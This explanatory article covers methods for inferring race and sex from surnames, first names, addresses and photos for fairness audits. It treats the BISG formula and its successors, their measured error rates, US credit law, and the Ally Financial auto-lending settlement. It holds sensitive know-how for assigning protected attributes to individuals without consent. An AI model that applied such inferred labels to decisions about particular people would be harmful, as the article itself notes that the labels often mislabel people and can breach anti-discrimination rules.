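# Inferring race and sex from names and images for fairness audits: methods, accuracy and ethics

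## Why auditors infer race and sex, and what exactly they infer

A fairness audit checks whether an institution or a machine treats groups of people differently, such as whether a bank turns down more Black applicants than white ones, or whether a face-recognition login shuts out more Black users than others. The auditor sorts people into groups, calculates how often each group got the loan or passed the check, and subtracts one rate from the other to find the disparity. This requires a race or sex for each person, but many records include neither. Auditors therefore use a surname, first name, address or photograph to assign each person an inferred label, which is a race or sex, or a probability of one, assigned without asking the person.

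### Why the records are empty

American credit law helps create the gap because it forbids lenders to discriminate by race but, for most loans, also forbids them to ask applicants their race. Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed (2020), in *Awareness in Practice*, trace this to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which Congress passed when lenders still required unmarried women to find a male cosigner. The act first covered sex and marital status, and Congress later added race and other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers Regulation B, which implements the act. Under *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a creditor may not ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. A form may offer "Ms." or "Mr." only if it states that the choice is optional.

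The ban covers car loans, credit cards and, for now, most small-business loans. The Federal Reserve, which wrote it, reasoned that lenders who cannot ask about race are less likely to act on it. In 1999 it proposed letting lenders collect the data voluntarily, but it dropped the idea in 2003 after more than 600 public comments. It feared that lenders would misuse the data, and it expected the data to be unreliable because each lender would collect it differently. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked researchers, regulators, banks and consumer groups about these concerns for its report *Fair Lending* (2008). They disagreed about the risk of misuse. Several researchers objected that small-business lenders often meet applicants in person and don't need to ask their race. There was far more agreement that the data would be unreliable, because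 few lenders would volunteer for extra scrutiny and those that did would tend to be the ones already complying well.

In 2003 the Federal Reserve made one exception, which lets a lender ask applicants about their race or sex to test its own compliance, provided it tells them that they need not answer. The lender can generally withhold the results from regulators, so the exception does little to help outside auditors.

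Mortgage lenders face the opposite rule. The CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires them to ask for the ethnicity, race and sex of anyone applying for a loan to buy or refinance a main home. A separate law, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, grew out of anger at banks that took deposits from city neighborhoods but would not lend there. At first it only required lenders to publish where their loans went. Later amendments added borrowers' race, sex and income. Regulators found that even these data were not enough to demonstrate discrimination and called for more, including data on rejected applications and loan pricing. Bogen and colleagues found no obvious reason for treating the two markets so differently, other than the separate histories of the two statutes.

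The rules are changing, although the general ban on asking about race and sex remains. Small-business lenders above a size threshold must start collecting owners' race and sex by January 2028, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB final rule narrows small business lending data collection requirements*. In July 2026, Regulation B also stopped recognizing disparate impact, the theory that a neutral policy can be unlawful because of its unequal effects (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). A lawsuit over that change followed in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

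Outside credit, the reasons for missing demographic data vary. Large American employers must collect it on their workers, but the tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, collects no data on race. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, note that researchers may not link the agency's files to the census records that would supply it. *Privacy Bias Trade Off* (2024) connects such gaps to "data minimization", the principle that an agency should collect and keep only what its task requires. The federal government has experimented with this principle for almost fifty years, and one result is that agencies cannot check their own programs for racial disparities. Technology platforms rarely get clear guidance on whether to collect demographic data, and many have not collected it.

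### What auditors use instead

The crudest substitute is a guess from one name. In 2008, the written guidance for bank examiners still suggested that they assume an applicant was Hispanic based on the last name, or female based on the first name. The standard method today is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and place of residence to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. A variant, BIFSG, adds the first name. Photographs are a newer source, and either software or human viewers can sort the faces in them by apparent race or sex.

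*Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) describes how widely such methods are used. Regulators apply them to car, personal and small-business loans. Health plans use them to compare disease rates and quality of care between groups, and economists use them to study lending and investment. Political campaigns buy voter files in which a data company has already filled in everyone's race. The US Treasury has used an extension of BISG to estimate which groups benefit from tax deductions.

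Some audits can do without labels for real people. In *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide for people who test AI systems, Bogen (2024) describes sending a résumé screener fictional applicants whose names are common in different communities and comparing their scores. An auditor can also compare zip codes with mostly Black and mostly white residents and draw conclusions only about the places. Both methods are useful and raise fewer privacy problems, but neither shows how the Black applicants in a particular bank's files fared. That question is hard to answer without some kind of label.

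### Self-identified, perceived and recorded

Self-identified race is what a person reports, perceived race is what an observer takes the person to be, and recorded race is what an official document or database holds. A woman who reports her race as Black might look white to most strangers and be listed as "other" in an old government file. A label that is right about one of these would be wrong about the other two. A person's own account, a stranger's impression and an identity document can also disagree about sex and gender.

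Recorded race is often a mix of the other kinds, as it is in mortgage data. If an applicant who comes in person declines to answer, the CFPB's *Appendix B to Part 1003* requires the loan officer to fill in ethnicity, race and sex "on the basis of visual observation or surname". A video application counts as in person. If the applicant declines online or by telephone, the lender reports the answer as not provided. Applicants may pick several races and detailed subgroups, such as Korean or Samoan, but the loan officer must choose from the broad categories, and between male and female. The same column therefore mixes applicants' own answers with loan officers' guesses. The lender must flag the guesses, and researchers who use the column as a benchmark should check the flag.

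Self-identified race is the usual benchmark for inferred labels, but it may be the wrong one for auditing decisions by people who judge race on sight. A loan officer who treats people differently on sight acts on the race he perceives. Say he approves 80% of the applicants he perceives as white and 60% of those he perceives as Black. If he perceives every white applicant as white, but also perceives 10 of every 100 self-identified Black applicants as white, he approves 62% of self-identified Black applicants. The gap in approval rates is then 18 percentage points by self-identified race, compared with 20 by perceived race. Greenwald and colleagues argue that where the two measures differ, perceived race may be more relevant to discrimination.

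That argument holds only when someone sees the person being judged. A formula that scores applicants on income and past debts doesn't use their faces. If it disadvantages Black applicants, it does so through things like wealth and credit history, so self-identified race seems the better measure. An employer reading a résumé is an intermediate case, because they can form an impression only from the name.

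The reference data determine which of these a label stands for at least as much as the input does. BISG uses census tables in which people (or someone in their household) reported their race, so its probabilities estimate self-identified race, even though it starts from a name that any stranger could read. A face classifier learns to reproduce the labels on its training photographs, so if people assigned those labels by looking at the pictures, its output estimates perceived race. Bogen advises auditors to distinguish clearly between perceived and "actual" characteristics. This is good advice, but the word "actual" wrongly suggests that one measure is the true one. Greenwald and colleagues treat their several measures as different dimensions of race and don't call any of them the truth. All of these measures also use the categories on the forms behind them, which often have no option for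 nonbinary people.

### Counting the errors

Once auditors have chosen a benchmark, they can count the errors. In an invented example, 20 of 100 loan applicants identify as Black. A method like BISG gives 12 applicants a 75% probability of being Black and the other 88 a 12.5% probability. The auditor wants one label per person, so each applicant gets the more likely one. This is called hard classification, and it labels the 12 "Black" and the 88 "not Black".

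| | Labelled Black | Labelled not Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify as Black | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Do not identify as Black | 3 | 77 | 80 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

This is a confusion matrix, which shows how many members of each true group received each label. The 3 people labeled "Black" who are not Black are false positives, and the 11 Black people whom the method did not label "Black" are false negatives.

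The method labels nine of the 20 Black people as Black, which machine-learning researchers call a recall of 45%. Of the 12 people it labels Black, nine are Black, a precision of 75%. The two measures are easy to confuse, and a vendor could truthfully advertise the 75% even though the method misses more than half of the group that the audit is about. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because the method gets 86 of the 100 people right, while labelling nobody Black would get 80 right.

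The second figure also depends on who is in the pool, so it can't be applied to another place without correcting for the makeup of the pool there. The method mislabels 3 of the 80 applicants who are not Black, a little under 4%. If it kept the same error rates in a town where only 5 applicants in 100 are Black, it would still find 45% of them, but the false positives would come from 95 applicants instead of 80. Fewer than four in ten of the people labelled Black would be Black.

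Calibration is a property of a method's probabilities, before they are converted to labels. A method is calibrated if, of the people to whom it gives a 70% probability of belonging to a group, about 70% do belong. The invented method is perfectly calibrated, since 9 of the 12 people at 75% are Black, as are 11 of the 88 people at 12.5%. Yet labeling each person by the more likely outcome gives 12 Black applicants instead of 20, because everyone at 12.5% is labeled not Black, including the 11 who are Black. Adding up the probabilities gives the correct total of 20 (12 × 0.75 + 88 × 0.125).

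The same thing happens in real files. *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial voter file, which gives each voter the single most likely race, with the race that some 6.4 million North Carolina voters had reported on their registration forms. The share labelled Black was 28.2% smaller than the share who had reported being Black. Poor calibration accounted for 16.3 points of the shortfall and picking the most likely label for the other 11.9, so better probabilities would have fixed only the first part. The common precaution of labelling only people whose probability is high, such as above 80%, made the skew worse and left many voters with no label.

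### Measuring a group and acting on a person

An auditor who wants a group average can often skip the labels and weight each person by their probability of belonging to the group. Dong and colleagues recommend this wherever the task allows. In the example above, it gives the right number of Black applicants but not necessarily the right disparity. The probabilities don't show whether the 11 Black applicants among the 88 got loans as often as the other 77, and if they did not, the weighted estimate will blur the difference. McCartan and colleagues find that the standard methods often understate racial disparities for this sort of reason.

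Averaging cannot correct labelling errors when someone acts on the label of a particular person. A campaign must either send a voter a leaflet or not, whatever the probability that the voter belongs to the group it wants to reach. If a regulator mailed compensation checks to everyone labelled Black in the table, three checks would go to people who are not Black, and 11 Black applicants would get nothing. Something similar happened after the government's settlement with the car lender Ally Financial, when some white borrowers received compensation.

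The FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of the manual that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation gives its bank examiners, repeats the rule that a creditor may not consider race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless another law permits or requires it. That wording makes no exception for race that the lender inferred instead of asking for. A bank may use the same software on the same names to estimate its approval gap or to adjust its decisions according to each applicant's inferred race, but the second use risks violating the rule even if the bank means to help.

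In practice, data produced for one use can easily be put to the other. Even an audit that reports only averages usually produces a probability for each person, and if those probabilities stay in the customer database, a marketing or underwriting team can use them later. Apart from the question of whether people should have a say before they are labeled, Bogen recommends methods that avoid storing such data in a form that can be traced to individuals, and limits on how long it is kept and who may use it.

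## How a surname and an address become a race probability

### From name lists to BISG

Before Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), analysts could guess a person's race from a name or an address, but had no good way to combine the two. Fiscella and Fremont (2006) reviewed both techniques in *Use of geocoding and surname analysis to estimate race and ethnicity*. In surname analysis, the analyst checks each name against a list of surnames common in a particular group and, for example, counts everyone with a listed Spanish surname as Hispanic. In geocoding, the analyst locates each address and looks up the racial makeup of its census tract, a neighborhood of a few thousand people. Surname lists are little help in telling Black Americans from white ones, because the two groups share many surnames, and neither are tract figures much help in a mixed neighborhood.

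A team led by Marc Elliott at the research institute RAND combined surname and address in 2008 using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. In 2009 the team created BISG by replacing its short surname lists with a Census Bureau table that gives the racial makeup of every common surname. The table provides a probability where the lists gave only a yes-or-no match. The surname Garcia, for example, gives a 91% probability of being Hispanic because 91% of people with that name chose Hispanic in the 2020 Census, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026).

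Take a person with surname s who lives in place g. For each racial group r, BISG calculates

P(r | g) × P(r | s) ÷ P(r)

and then divides each result by the sum of them all, so that the person's probabilities add up to 100%. P(r | g) is the group's share of the people in that place, P(r | s) is its share of the people with that surname, and P(r) is its share of the whole population. The division by P(r) is there because the size of the group already affects both of the other terms and would otherwise count twice.

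This calculation is exact only if surname and residence are independent given race. Among Black Americans, for instance, people named Smith would have to be spread across the country in the same way as people named Williams.

### The same surname in two neighborhoods

In the 2010 Census, 70.9% of people named Smith were white and 23.1% were Black, according to *Estimating Missing Race and Ethnicity Data with Surname and Geolocation* (Tessin, 2022), a presentation of the GAO's work with BISG. The national shares below are from the 2020 Census, as given in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026). A real application would take both sets of shares from the same census, but doing so here would change the results by little more than a percentage point. The two neighborhoods are invented.

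| | White | Black | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people named Smith | 70.9% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Share of the population | 57.8% | 12.1% | 30.1% |
| First row ÷ second row | 1.23 | 1.91 | 0.20 |
| Mostly Black tract (invented) | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| **BISG probability there** | **11%** | **88%** | **1%** |
| Mostly white tract (invented) | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| **BISG probability there** | **90%** | **8%** | **2%** |

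The name Smith is mild evidence that a person is Black, because it is nearly twice as common among Black Americans as in the whole population. The address is much stronger evidence. If a Black woman named Smith moves from the first tract to the second, her estimated probability of being Black falls from 88% to 8%, and an auditor who gives each person the most likely label would now record her as white.

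### Distinctive surnames and shared ones

The same arithmetic gives a very different result for Garcia. Hispanic people are 18.7% of the population and 91% of people named Garcia, so the surname multiplies the odds of being Hispanic by more than 40. Even in a tract where only 5% of residents are Hispanic, the estimated probability that someone named Garcia is Hispanic is about 70%. Zhou is even more distinctive, since 98.2% of people with that surname were Asian or Pacific Islander in 2010.

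Black Americans have few surnames like that. In Tessin's table of the five most common names, the Black share ranges from 23.1% for Smith to 47.7% for Williams, which is 45.8% white. Hispanic surnames are also more concentrated than others. The ten most common cover 14.2% of Hispanic people, while the top ten among white people cover 4.4%. A Census Bureau geographer says this is because the common Hispanic names come from a single language.

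Tessin concludes from validation studies that BISG is less accurate for Black and white people than for Asian and Hispanic people, which is a fair description of the surnames but doesn't hold in every population. Argyle and Barber (2023), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, ran BISG on the 2018 voter files of Florida and North Carolina, where voters report their race when they register. They added party registration to surname and address and gave each voter the most likely label. In Florida this missed 15% of Hispanic voters, 34% of Black voters and 48% of Asian voters. In North Carolina it missed 24% of Hispanic voters and 34% of both Black and Asian voters.

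One reason is that Asian people are only 1 or 2% of voters in these states, so a surname they share with another group usually predicts the other group. *lBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) found that most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. The other causes are gaps in the census tables, which omit some Asian surnames and some Asian residents.

### When surname and residence go together

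The independence assumption implies that a racial group has the same mix of surnames everywhere. Greengard and Gelman (2024), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, point to Fort Lee, New Jersey, where Korean surnames are common. Across the river in Manhattan, Asian surnames are much more likely to be Chinese. BISG uses the same national figures for Korean surnames in both places, so it gives them too little weight in Fort Lee. Imai, Olivella and Rosenman (2022), in *Addressing census data problems in race imputation*, give the example of Santos, which may be a common Hispanic name in one area and, in another, a common name among Brazilian Americans, whom the census generally counts as white and not Hispanic.

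Greengard and Gelman measured how much error the independence assumption causes. They used voters' own answers in Florida's 2020 voter file to calculate the race shares for each surname, each county and the whole state, then ran BISG on the same voters. Because these inputs were exact, any remaining error had to come from the assumption.

Statewide, BISG's errors were small. It overestimated the number of Hispanic voters by 1.9% and underestimated the number of Black voters by 2.1%. Its errors within counties were much larger. It underestimated the Hispanic population in 88% of counties, and in nearly half by at least a quarter. It also undercounted Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90% of counties. Overestimates in the remaining counties offset these errors in the state total. This should worry an auditor, because a regional bank's customers resemble the population of a few counties more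 than that of a whole state.

### Errors that follow income

Argyle and Barber sorted voters by the median income of their census tract and found that BISG's error rate varied with income for most racial groups. BISG mislabeled about half of Black voters in tracts with a median income between $50,000 and $60,000, and nearly all of them in the wealthiest tracts. It also mislabeled Hispanic voters more often in richer tracts, though the trend was weaker. White voters had the opposite pattern, with the most errors in the poorest tracts. For Asian voters, the error rate stayed near 50% at all incomes.

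As the Smith example shows, when a surname is common in several groups, the address determines BISG's estimate. BISG then misclassifies "local minorities", people whose race differs from that of most of their neighbors. In the United States, Black families in rich neighborhoods are often local minorities. Outcomes that depend on income, such as loan approval, will therefore tend to differ between the Black people whom BISG identifies and those it misses. Minority women are also especially hard to classify, probably because women more often change their surname when they marry, sometimes to that of a husband of another race.

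Argyle and Barber tried to correct the pattern by feeding the BISG probabilities, along with details about the voter and the neighborhood, into a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. They trained it on 80% of the Florida file, with extra weight on small groups. The share of Black voters missed fell from 34% to 23% in the rest of the Florida file, and from 34% to 27% in North Carolina, whose data the model had never used. Overall error in Florida fell only from 15.1% to 14.2%, because the model missed slightly more white voters. The new probabilities also depend partly on neighborhood income and political activity, which makes them awkward for auditors studying how those things differ by race.

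### The 2020 name files, and who is missing from them

Until 2026, BISG relied on surnames from the 2010 Census. In April of that year, the Census Bureau released the 2020 tables, which list every name that at least 100 people reported. Dasanaike and Imai count 156,620 surnames and 53,616 first names in the tables; the Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) gives one more surname and one fewer first name. The surnames cover 90.2% of the population and the first names 91.1%.

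The bureau's list of first names from the 2020 Census is the first to come from the census itself, and it breaks the names down by race. The only earlier list, published after the 1990 Census, came from a follow-up survey, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *First Name Data From the 2020 Census* (2026).

The bureau alters the counts slightly to protect privacy, which may noticeably change the racial shares for a name that barely passes the threshold. The alterations also produced some negative numbers, which the bureau removed from the main files. Old tables are most out of date for Asian Americans, because all but one of the fastest-growing surnames among the top 1,000 between 2010 and 2020 were predominantly Asian.

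For a surname that isn't in the table, most software substitutes the national racial shares. The surname then cancels out of the formula, so the person's probabilities are the racial makeup of the tract. In North Carolina and Florida, Dasanaike and Imai could not find the surnames of 16 to 18% of Asian voters, compared with 6 to 11% of white voters. They put the share for Hispanic voters at 10 to 12%, but their breakdown of voters with listed and unlisted surnames implies about 30%.

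They blame the 100-person threshold, which excludes names that are common in immigrant communities but rare nationally. The way people write their names probably matters too. All three of their examples of Hispanic voters with unlisted names have double surnames, such as Martinez-Vega, which combines two common names. Imai and colleagues, who cleaned up punctuation and added a separate list of Spanish surnames, failed to match only 4% of Hispanic voters in six Southern states. An auditor may be able to match many of the missing people by cleaning up the names before trying more complex methods.

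### Adding the first name

BIFSG, which Voicu proposed in 2018, multiplies the BISG result for each group by the group's share of people with the first name, divided by its share of the population. If the Smith in the mostly white tract has a first name whose holders are 60% Black and 25% white (again invented figures), the probability that she is Black rises from 8% to 51%. A first name can thus supply some of the information that Black Americans' surnames lack.

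Voicu used 279,000 mortgage applications to test whether adding first names improves predictions. Chalavadi, Pastor and Leitch (2025), in *LSTM+Geo with xgBoost Filtering*, report that the average correlation between predicted and actual race in that test rose from 0.82 to 0.84. The largest increase was for Black applicants, from 0.71 to 0.75. In their own comparison on Florida and North Carolina voters, first names raised accuracy from 82.9% to 86.8%. A test at the Social Security Administration found a gain of less than one point.

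Voicu had to build a table of first names from mortgage records, which underrepresent young people and people with low incomes. The 2020 Census file removes that problem, but using first names still requires the extra assumption that first name and surname are independent given race. Dasanaike and Imai think this assumption is particularly doubtful for Asian Americans, because each ethnic group has its own typical pairings.

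Better guesses about individuals do not always give better estimates for groups. Chasalow and colleagues used BISG and BIFSG, which adds first names, to estimate the share of each racial group registered as Democrats in each county of Florida and North Carolina. Adding first names reduced the typical error in five of eight comparisons, but increased it for Black voters in both states.

### Repairing the neighborhood counts

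BISG multiplies by each group's share of the local population, so someone named Gutiérrez who lives on a block where the census counted no Hispanic residents gets a zero probability of being Hispanic. The count may be zero because the family moved in after the census, the census missed them, or noise added to protect privacy changed the number. Across six Southern states, Imai and colleagues found almost 1 million registered voters living on blocks where the 2010 Census had counted nobody of their race. This was true of 20% of Asian voters and 1% of white voters.

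Fully Bayesian BISG (fBISG) treats the census count as an imperfect measurement. For each racial group on a block, it takes the census count, adds one, and then adds the number of other voters on the block whom the model currently assigns to that group. If the census counted no Asian residents but the model has assigned two other voters to that group, the zero becomes a three. The model then draws a race at random for each voter according to the new probabilities, updates the counts and starts again. It does this 1,500 times and discards the first 500 rounds, when the results are still settling. A voter's final probability for each race is the share of the remaining 1,000 rounds in which the model drew that race.

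The team also compiled the racial makeup of surnames, first names and middle names from the six states' voter files. To keep the test fair, they left out each state's names when predicting the race of its voters. The table shows the percentage of voters who got the wrong label, overall and by the race they reported.

| | Standard BISG | Counts repaired | Names added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
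| All voters | 16.7 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| White | 9.0 | 6.6 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Black | 27.5 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 17.8 |
| Hispanic | 19.4 | 16.6 | 24.1 | 11.8 |
| Asian | 49.9 | 39.9 | 41.4 | 30.3 |

Together, the two repairs correctly labeled about 1.7 million more people. Adding names without repairing the counts made the results worse for Hispanic voters, and the extra names also somewhat worsened calibration for Hispanic and Asian voters. The best version still mislabeled three in ten Asian voters.

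### Forcing the totals to match

Greengard and Gelman address a different weakness, that BISG's probabilities don't necessarily add up to the right total for each race. Their method, also known as calibrated BISG, uses raking, an old technique for adjusting survey data. The analyst first calculates BISG probabilities for every registered voter in a state and adds them up by race. If they add up to 900,000 Hispanic voters but a government survey of voters indicates 1 million, the analyst multiplies every voter's Hispanic probability by 10/9, and makes similar corrections for the other groups. Each voter's probabilities then no longer add up to 100%, so the analyst rescales them, which changes the state totals again. The analyst repeats both steps until each voter's probabilities add up to 100% and the state totals match the survey.

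In a 2020 test, raking cut the average error in the size of each racial group from 10% to 4% in Florida and from 7% to 3% in North Carolina. Greengard and Gelman ran this test on a subset of voters chosen to match the survey's racial makeup, so the totals were correct by design. In practice, the racial makeup of the voter file differs from the survey's, especially in North Carolina.

Their formula only partly relaxes the independence assumption, though they present the method as a way to drop it. For voters with a given surname in a given county, the adjustment is one multiplier per race, the same across the state. These multipliers can correct a statewide bias, such as BISG's overestimate of Florida's Asian and Pacific Islander voters by more than 25%, but they can't account for Korean surnames clustering in one town. Much of the gain probably comes from correcting the statewide bias. A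 lender's auditor would also lack the data the method needs, because nobody has a reliable survey of the racial makeup of one bank's applicants.

### Estimating the names that are not in the table

Dasanaike and Imai introduced embedding-powered BISG, or eBISG, in April 2026 to handle surnames missing from the table. It uses a language-processing model to convert each name into a text embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers, so that names with related spellings or origins get similar numbers. A small neural network then learns from the 156,620 listed surnames how these numbers relate to race. For an unlisted surname, the network estimates the racial shares from the name's similarity to listed ones, and the estimate goes into the ordinary BISG formula. For listed surnames, eBISG gives the same result as ordinary BISG.

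A second version does the same for first names. A third uses the first, middle and last names together, so it can learn from combinations of names that BIFSG has to treat separately. Because no census table lists full names, Dasanaike and Imai trained this version on 2 million voters from Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and South Carolina who had reported their race.

They tested all of them on a million voters each from Florida and North Carolina. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, standard BISG's estimate of the Hispanic share in a typical tract was off by 12.2 percentage points. The surname version reduced this error to 9.6 points and the full-name version to 3.0. For the Asian share, the error fell from 6.2 points to 5.5 and then to 2.8. In Florida, the full-name version reduced the Hispanic error by less, from 8.1 points to 5.3, perhaps because Hispanic voters are much rarer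 in the states that supplied the training data. Across all voters the gains were modest, since most people's surnames were already in the table. In North Carolina, for example, the Hispanic error fell from 4.5 points to 4.0.

Dasanaike and Imai also found that better estimates for unlisted names greatly weakened the link between income and error. They conclude that the pattern Argyle and Barber described comes largely from the missing surnames rather than from a basic flaw in BISG. Their evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because this part of the analysis covers only voters with unlisted surnames, about 12% of the sample. Argyle and Barber's main explanation concerned names like Brown and Johnson, which have always been in the table. A Black voter named Smith in a rich white suburb gets the same 8% under the surname version of eBISG as under BISG. The full-name version could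 help if analysts applied it to everyone, but its gains for people with listed surnames were small.

### Replacing the table with a list

All of these methods need a table of names by race. Few countries publish one, and the United States lacks one for groups such as Korean or Japanese Americans. Later in 2026, Chasalow and colleagues proposed list-powered BISG (ℓBISG), which needs only a list of typical names for each group. A language model can write these lists. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash for surnames typical of people of, for example, Chinese or Indian descent, repeated each request six times, and kept up to 1,000 surnames per racial group.

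Such a list predicts race poorly on its own. Only 17% of the Florida voters with a surname on the model's Asian list, which included Lee, were Asian, compared with 64% for a list drawn from the census table. ℓBISG therefore uses the lists only to group surnames. A neural network scores every surname in the data by its resemblance to the names on each list, and the method clusters surnames with similar scores.

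The method then uses geography to estimate how common each surname cluster is in each racial group. Suppose, with invented figures, that one town is 10% Asian and 6% of its residents have a surname in a certain cluster, while a second town is 30% Asian and 16% of its residents have such a surname. If the rate within each group is the same in both towns, then 51% of Asian residents and 1% of everyone else must have a surname in the cluster. With many towns, a regression finds the rates that fit best, and Bayes' rule turns them into a probability for each person. This still requires a form of independence, but a weaker one. Hispanic residents can have mostly Mexican surnames in one county and mostly Cuban surnames in another, as long as both kinds fall into the same cluster.

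ℓBISG identified white voters in Florida and North Carolina, and Hispanic voters in Florida, almost as well as standard BISG did. It was worse for Black and Asian voters, and for Hispanic voters in North Carolina. Where a good census table exists, there is little reason to replace it, though ℓBISG can cover names the table lacks.

The 1900 Census provided a harder test. It recorded Chinese and Japanese residents separately, but its published tables give only their combined number in each county. Chasalow and colleagues treated the split as unknown and estimated it from how often surnames on each group's list appeared in each county. This assumes that nobody outside a group has a surname on its list, but 81% of the people with a surname on the Chinese list were not Asian, because spellings such as Law and Hay are also English or Scottish names. The method still worked because these people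 made up only 0.4% of the non-Asian population.

Across 75.8 million records, the method's average precision, which is 1 when every true member of a group ranks above everyone else, was 0.52 for Chinese residents and 0.72 for Japanese residents. With the true county figures, it would have been 0.52 and 0.73. The estimated county shares alone scored 0.12 and 0.37. However, the method's highest probabilities were overestimates. Of the people it gave about a 97% probability of being Japanese, 73% were.

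The third test predicted religious sect in Lebanon instead of race in the United States. Lebanon's 2018 voter file records the sect of some 3.7 million people, and the language model, prompted in Arabic, listed surnames for the seven largest sects. Most Lebanese towns and villages have one dominant sect, so location alone predicted sect well. Adding surnames helped most for the Armenian Orthodox, whose average precision rose from 0.48 to 0.73. It helped less for the smaller Christian sects, which share many surnames with larger ones. When Chasalow and colleagues estimated the share of young adults in each sect by district, the typical error fell from 5.9 percentage points with location alone to 1.9 with ℓBISG.

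The Lebanese result would be harder to achieve in a country without similar voter records. Lebanon has not held a census since 1932, so the researchers had to calculate each locality's mix of sects from the same voter file whose labels they were trying to predict. An auditor without such a file would have to estimate the local mix from the lists themselves, as in the 1900 test. That works only if the groups have largely separate surnames, and in Lebanon 57% of voters had a surname that appeared on more than one list.

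## Ally Financial: a lending settlement built on inferred race

In December 2013, the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered the car lender Ally Financial to pay $80 million to borrowers who had allegedly paid more because of their race or national origin. Ally also had to pay an $18 million penalty. The agencies estimated that there were about 235,000 victims. Ally's files did not record borrowers' race, so the agencies inferred it from names and addresses using BISG. They later used the same kind of probabilities to decide who would receive payments.

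### How dealers marked up loans

Ally bought loans from more than 12,000 car dealers. When a customer applied for financing, Ally used the customer's credit to set the lowest interest rate it would accept and told the dealer that rate. The dealer could then charge up to 2.5 percentage points more (2 points for loans longer than five years or for the riskiest borrowers), and Ally paid dealers out of the extra interest. A customer who qualified for 5% might therefore get a loan at 7%.

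Congress had barred the CFPB from regulating most car dealers, so it pursued the lender for allowing the mark-ups. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013), the two agencies analyzed more than 800,000 loans that Ally bought in the year to March 2012. They estimated that Black borrowers paid mark-ups 0.29 percentage points higher than similar white borrowers did. The gap was 0.20 points for Hispanic borrowers and 0.22 for Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers.

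The agencies counted borrowers in these groups as overcharged if their mark-up exceeded the average for white borrowers. They estimated that 100,000 Black, 125,000 Hispanic and 10,000 Asian or Pacific Islander borrowers had been overcharged by the end of 2013. The average cost over the life of the loan was more than $300 for Black borrowers and more than $200 for borrowers in the other two groups. Ally accepted the order without admitting or denying these findings, but it denied the allegations in a statement reported in American Banker's *CFPB, DOJ Using Force to Change Auto Lending Industry*.

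### From probabilities to dollars

The agencies put each borrower's BISG probabilities directly into a regression instead of giving the borrower a single label. The regression estimates how much the mark-up rises as the probability of being Black rises. In an invented example, half of a lender's customers each have an 80% probability of being Black and pay an average mark-up of 1.24 percentage points, while the other half each have a 20% probability and pay an average of 1.06. The mark-up rises by 0.18 points as the probability rises by 60 points, so the regression estimates a mark-up gap of 0.30 points between someone who is certainly Black and someone who certainly is not.

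Another lender under investigation proposed a different calculation, which in effect counts each borrower partly in each racial group, according to the probabilities, and compares the groups' weighted averages. In the example, it gives a gap of 0.11 points. The true gap is 0.30 if dealers charge Black customers higher mark-ups wherever they live, but 0.11 if everyone in the first half pays more regardless of race, perhaps because of the dealers in their area.

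The CFPB's staff understood this problem before the Ally settlement. *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy* (2015), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, includes extracts from a draft CFPB memo of April 2013 that compared the two methods. The memo's drafters thought the regression might overestimate disparities and the alternative would almost certainly underestimate them. They recommended keeping the regression while bearing in mind that the alternative might suggest a lower bound.

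The CFPB then converted the gap into a dollar amount. Baines and Courchane (2014) describe the procedure in *Fair Lending: Implications for the Indirect Auto Finance Market*, a study for the lenders' trade group, the American Financial Services Association. The CFPB applied the estimated gap to every loan, weighted the result by the borrower's probability of belonging to the group, and added up the amounts, assuming that nobody would repay early. It then added a fixed sum, such as $150, for each person harmed, to cover indirect costs. Overcounting Black borrowers would therefore inflate both amounts, and overestimating the gap would inflate the first one further.

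### Two tests on mortgage data

The CFPB published its method nine months after the settlement, following repeated requests from members of Congress. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications for which lenders had recorded race. The researchers had dropped 12% of the original sample, almost always because the applicant's surname was not in the census table.

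| | Recorded | BISG estimate | Error | Share found with an 80% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 157,856 | 151,832 | −4% | 88% |
| Black | 11,871 | 14,262 | +20% | 39% |
| Hispanic | 11,073 | 11,516 | +4% | 65% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8,646 | 9,567 | +11% | 73% |

The last column counts only group members with a probability of at least 80%. The CFPB cited the loss of members below such thresholds as a reason to use the probabilities themselves. It also reported that, 95% of the time, BISG gave a randomly chosen Black applicant a higher probability of being Black than a randomly chosen applicant of another race. That is a good result, but a method can rank people well and still overcount Black applicants by 20%. BISG was nearly useless for Native American and multiracial applicants, with correlations of 0.06 and 0.05 between predicted and recorded race.

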